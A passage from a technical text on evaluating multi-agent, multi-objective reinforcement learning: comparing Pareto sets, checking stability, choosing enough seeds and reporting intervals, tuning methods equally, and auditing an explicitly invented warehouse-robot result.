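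*Expected utility* measures how well the set would serve people with different priorities. For each choice of preference weights, it takes the highest weighted sum that any policy in the set achieves, then averages these sums over the weights people might have. If speed has weight w, the first policy scores 1 + 2w and the second 3 − 2w. The higher score is always between 2 and 3, and averages 2.5 if every w is equally likely.

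The policy at (2, 2) scores 2 whatever the weights, so it never beats the better of the other two. Adding it therefore raises hypervolume by a fifth but leaves expected utility at 2.5. Which measure is more suitable depends on the users. Someone who judges a policy by its lower score would prefer the new policy, rating it 2 and the better of the first two 1.

Hypervolume depends on the choice of reference point and units, and expected utility depends on how common each set of weights is assumed to be. A report should state these choices and also show the points, since two sets of points can have the same score but suit different people.

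*MOMAland*, the first public collection of tests for several agents with several objectives, can be used for such comparisons. It has more than ten environments, which differ in the number of agents, whether the agents take turns or act at once, and whether they share a reward. The collection includes baseline methods for only some of the problems. For others, researchers haven't yet settled what counts as a solution, so there is no optimum to compare with.

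### When the agents have their own rewards

When agents have separate interests, the total return can hide unfairness and instability. In the game with the sacrifice, the division with the highest permitted total left one agent no better off than it would have been alone. An evaluation should therefore report the worst-off agent's return alongside the total.

It should also report how much each agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour. For agent i this is

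gain = (highest return that agent i could get while the others keep their policies) − (agent i's current return)

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two agents trained on the summed reward both cooperate and get 2 each. Either could get 7 by defecting, a gain of 5. When both have committed to the mediator, an agent that leaves gets at most 0 instead of 2, so its best option is to stay and the gain is zero.

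In larger games nobody can calculate the highest possible return, so the practical test is to freeze the other agents and train a new one against them using only its own reward. If the new agent does better than the one it replaced, the arrangement isn't stable. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the arrangement is stable, because the new agent may have failed to find a profitable deviation. The new agent should get at least as much training as the original.

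### How many runs are enough

Training depends on a *random seed*, the number that determines the initial networks and every random choice afterwards. The same method can succeed with one seed and fail with another. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured the effect by training every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. It then calculated the 95% confidence interval that a smaller number of seeds would have given:

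| Seeds | Typical 95% interval around the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | ± 90% |
| 3 | ± 40% |
| 5 | ± 22% |

An average score of 100 from three seeds is typically uncertain by about 40 points in either direction. On two of the tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 seeds did, because the first few runs happened to give similar scores. The experiments on PCMA, MIRL and MGDA++ each used three seeds.

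According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that comparing averages without confidence intervals, using five runs per game, produces false positives more than half of the time. If two methods are equally good, one will still have the higher average, and in about half of all comparisons it will be the new one. When Agarwal and colleagues took the uncertainty into account, several well-known improvements on a set of Atari games disappeared or reversed.

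They recommend the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs have win rates of 0, 80, 82, 84, 86, 88, 90 and 92%. The ordinary mean is about 75%, even though seven of the eight runs reached at least 80%. The interquartile mean is 85%, but it ignores the failed run. Anyone who plans to train a system once and deploy it would want to know that one run in eight failed, so papers should report the number of failures alongside the average.

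Researchers often use the *bootstrap* to get an interval for such a mean. They draw a new sample from the runs they have, allowing repeats, and calculate its mean. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the means as the interval. When there are several tasks, they sample from each one separately so that every task keeps its share of the runs.

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed how researchers in this field had evaluated their methods and proposed a common standard. Tessera and colleagues' evaluation is an example of careful practice in 2026. They tuned the settings for each scenario, trained with ten seeds and evaluated the agents over 32 episodes after every 5% of training. They cite Gorsane and colleagues for this schedule. They reported interquartile means with bootstrap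 intervals.

They also compared pairs of runs that differed only in memory, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes into account the size and direction of each difference. With three pairs, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/8, so three seeds on one task can't produce a significant result at the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the new method wins every time. With five pairs, the p-value can be as low as 1/32, which is below the threshold.

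### Equal tuning and equal compute

Running more seeds doesn't make a comparison fair if only one of the methods has good settings. In one task in *CRAX*, narrowing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the scores of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a rival that had been beating them. Papadopoulos and colleagues used default or published settings for all their methods and report that tuning had no significant effect in early tests. Given the experience with QMIX on StarCraft, that choice is a reason to treat their rankings with some caution. They also report 75% confidence intervals, which with five seeds are about half as wide as 95% intervals.

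A fair search gives each method the same budget, but the best score it finds is usually partly due to luck. If 11 settings are equally good and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the 11 scores will be about 8 points too high on average. The designer should therefore train the chosen setting again with new seeds and report only those results. This applies to both the learned method's settings and the baseline's weights.

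Methods trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that QMIX took eight hours on the foraging tasks and MAPPO took two, but on the tasks with images QMIX took 40 hours and MAPPO took 82. A comparison should equalise the number of steps if experience comes from real robots, and computing time if it comes from a fast simulator.

### An audit of an invented result

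Suppose a team of four warehouse robots learns from two objectives, speed and safety. The warehouse scores the robots by parcels delivered per hour minus five for each collision. The developers add a network that learns how each robot should weigh the two objectives. Over three seeds, the robots average a score of 85 with learned weights and 75 with equal weights, and the developers conclude that learning the weights works.

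An auditor first counts the runs. The developers had tried nine settings of the learned method before choosing one, but had done no tuning for the baseline. The auditor therefore gives fixed weights nine runs as well, with the weight on speed going from 0.1 to 0.9 and all robots using the same weights. The best run scores 89, with 0.7 on speed. Each method then gets ten runs with new seeds, which take about the same computing time:

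| Method | Parcels per hour | Collisions per hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, equal weights | 82 | 2.4 | 70 |
| MAPPO, equal weights | 86 | 2.0 | 76 |
| MAPPO, random weights for each robot | 88 | 2.2 | 77 |
| MAPPO, learned weights | 98 | 3.0 | 83 |
| MAPPO, 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety | 94 | 2.0 | 84 |

The score for the best fixed weights drops from 89 to 84 because the search selected them partly by luck. If the scores in each row have a standard deviation of 5, the 95% interval for the difference between two rows is about ± 4.7 points. Learned weights beat equal weights by 7 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 11.7, so that part of the claim holds up. Random weights score barely higher than equal ones, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain.

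However, the learned weights score 1 point lower than the searched ones, with an interval from −5.7 to 3.7, so the two could be equally good or either could be slightly better. Narrowing the interval to ±2 would take about 48 seeds per method, which is probably not worth the money. In the training logs, the learned weight on speed had settled near 0.7 for all four robots by halfway through training and stayed there, which suggests that the network had found a fixed weighting, as a search does.

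The two methods also reach similar scores in different ways. With the learned weights, the team delivers four more parcels per hour and has one more collision. If the manager decides to deduct ten parcels from the score for each collision instead of five, the scores become 68 with the learned weights and 74 with the fixed ones.

Learning could still help in two situations that this test leaves out. If the robots needed four different pairs of weights, a search in steps of a tenth would have 6,561 combinations to try, far more than the budget allows. And if the best balance changed between quiet and busy days, a network that takes current conditions as input could adjust to them, unlike fixed weights. The developers could test the second case by training both versions on a mixture of quiet and busy days and scoring each kind of day separately. Until they have done so, the warehouse should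 use the fixed weights, which are cheaper to maintain and easier to explain.
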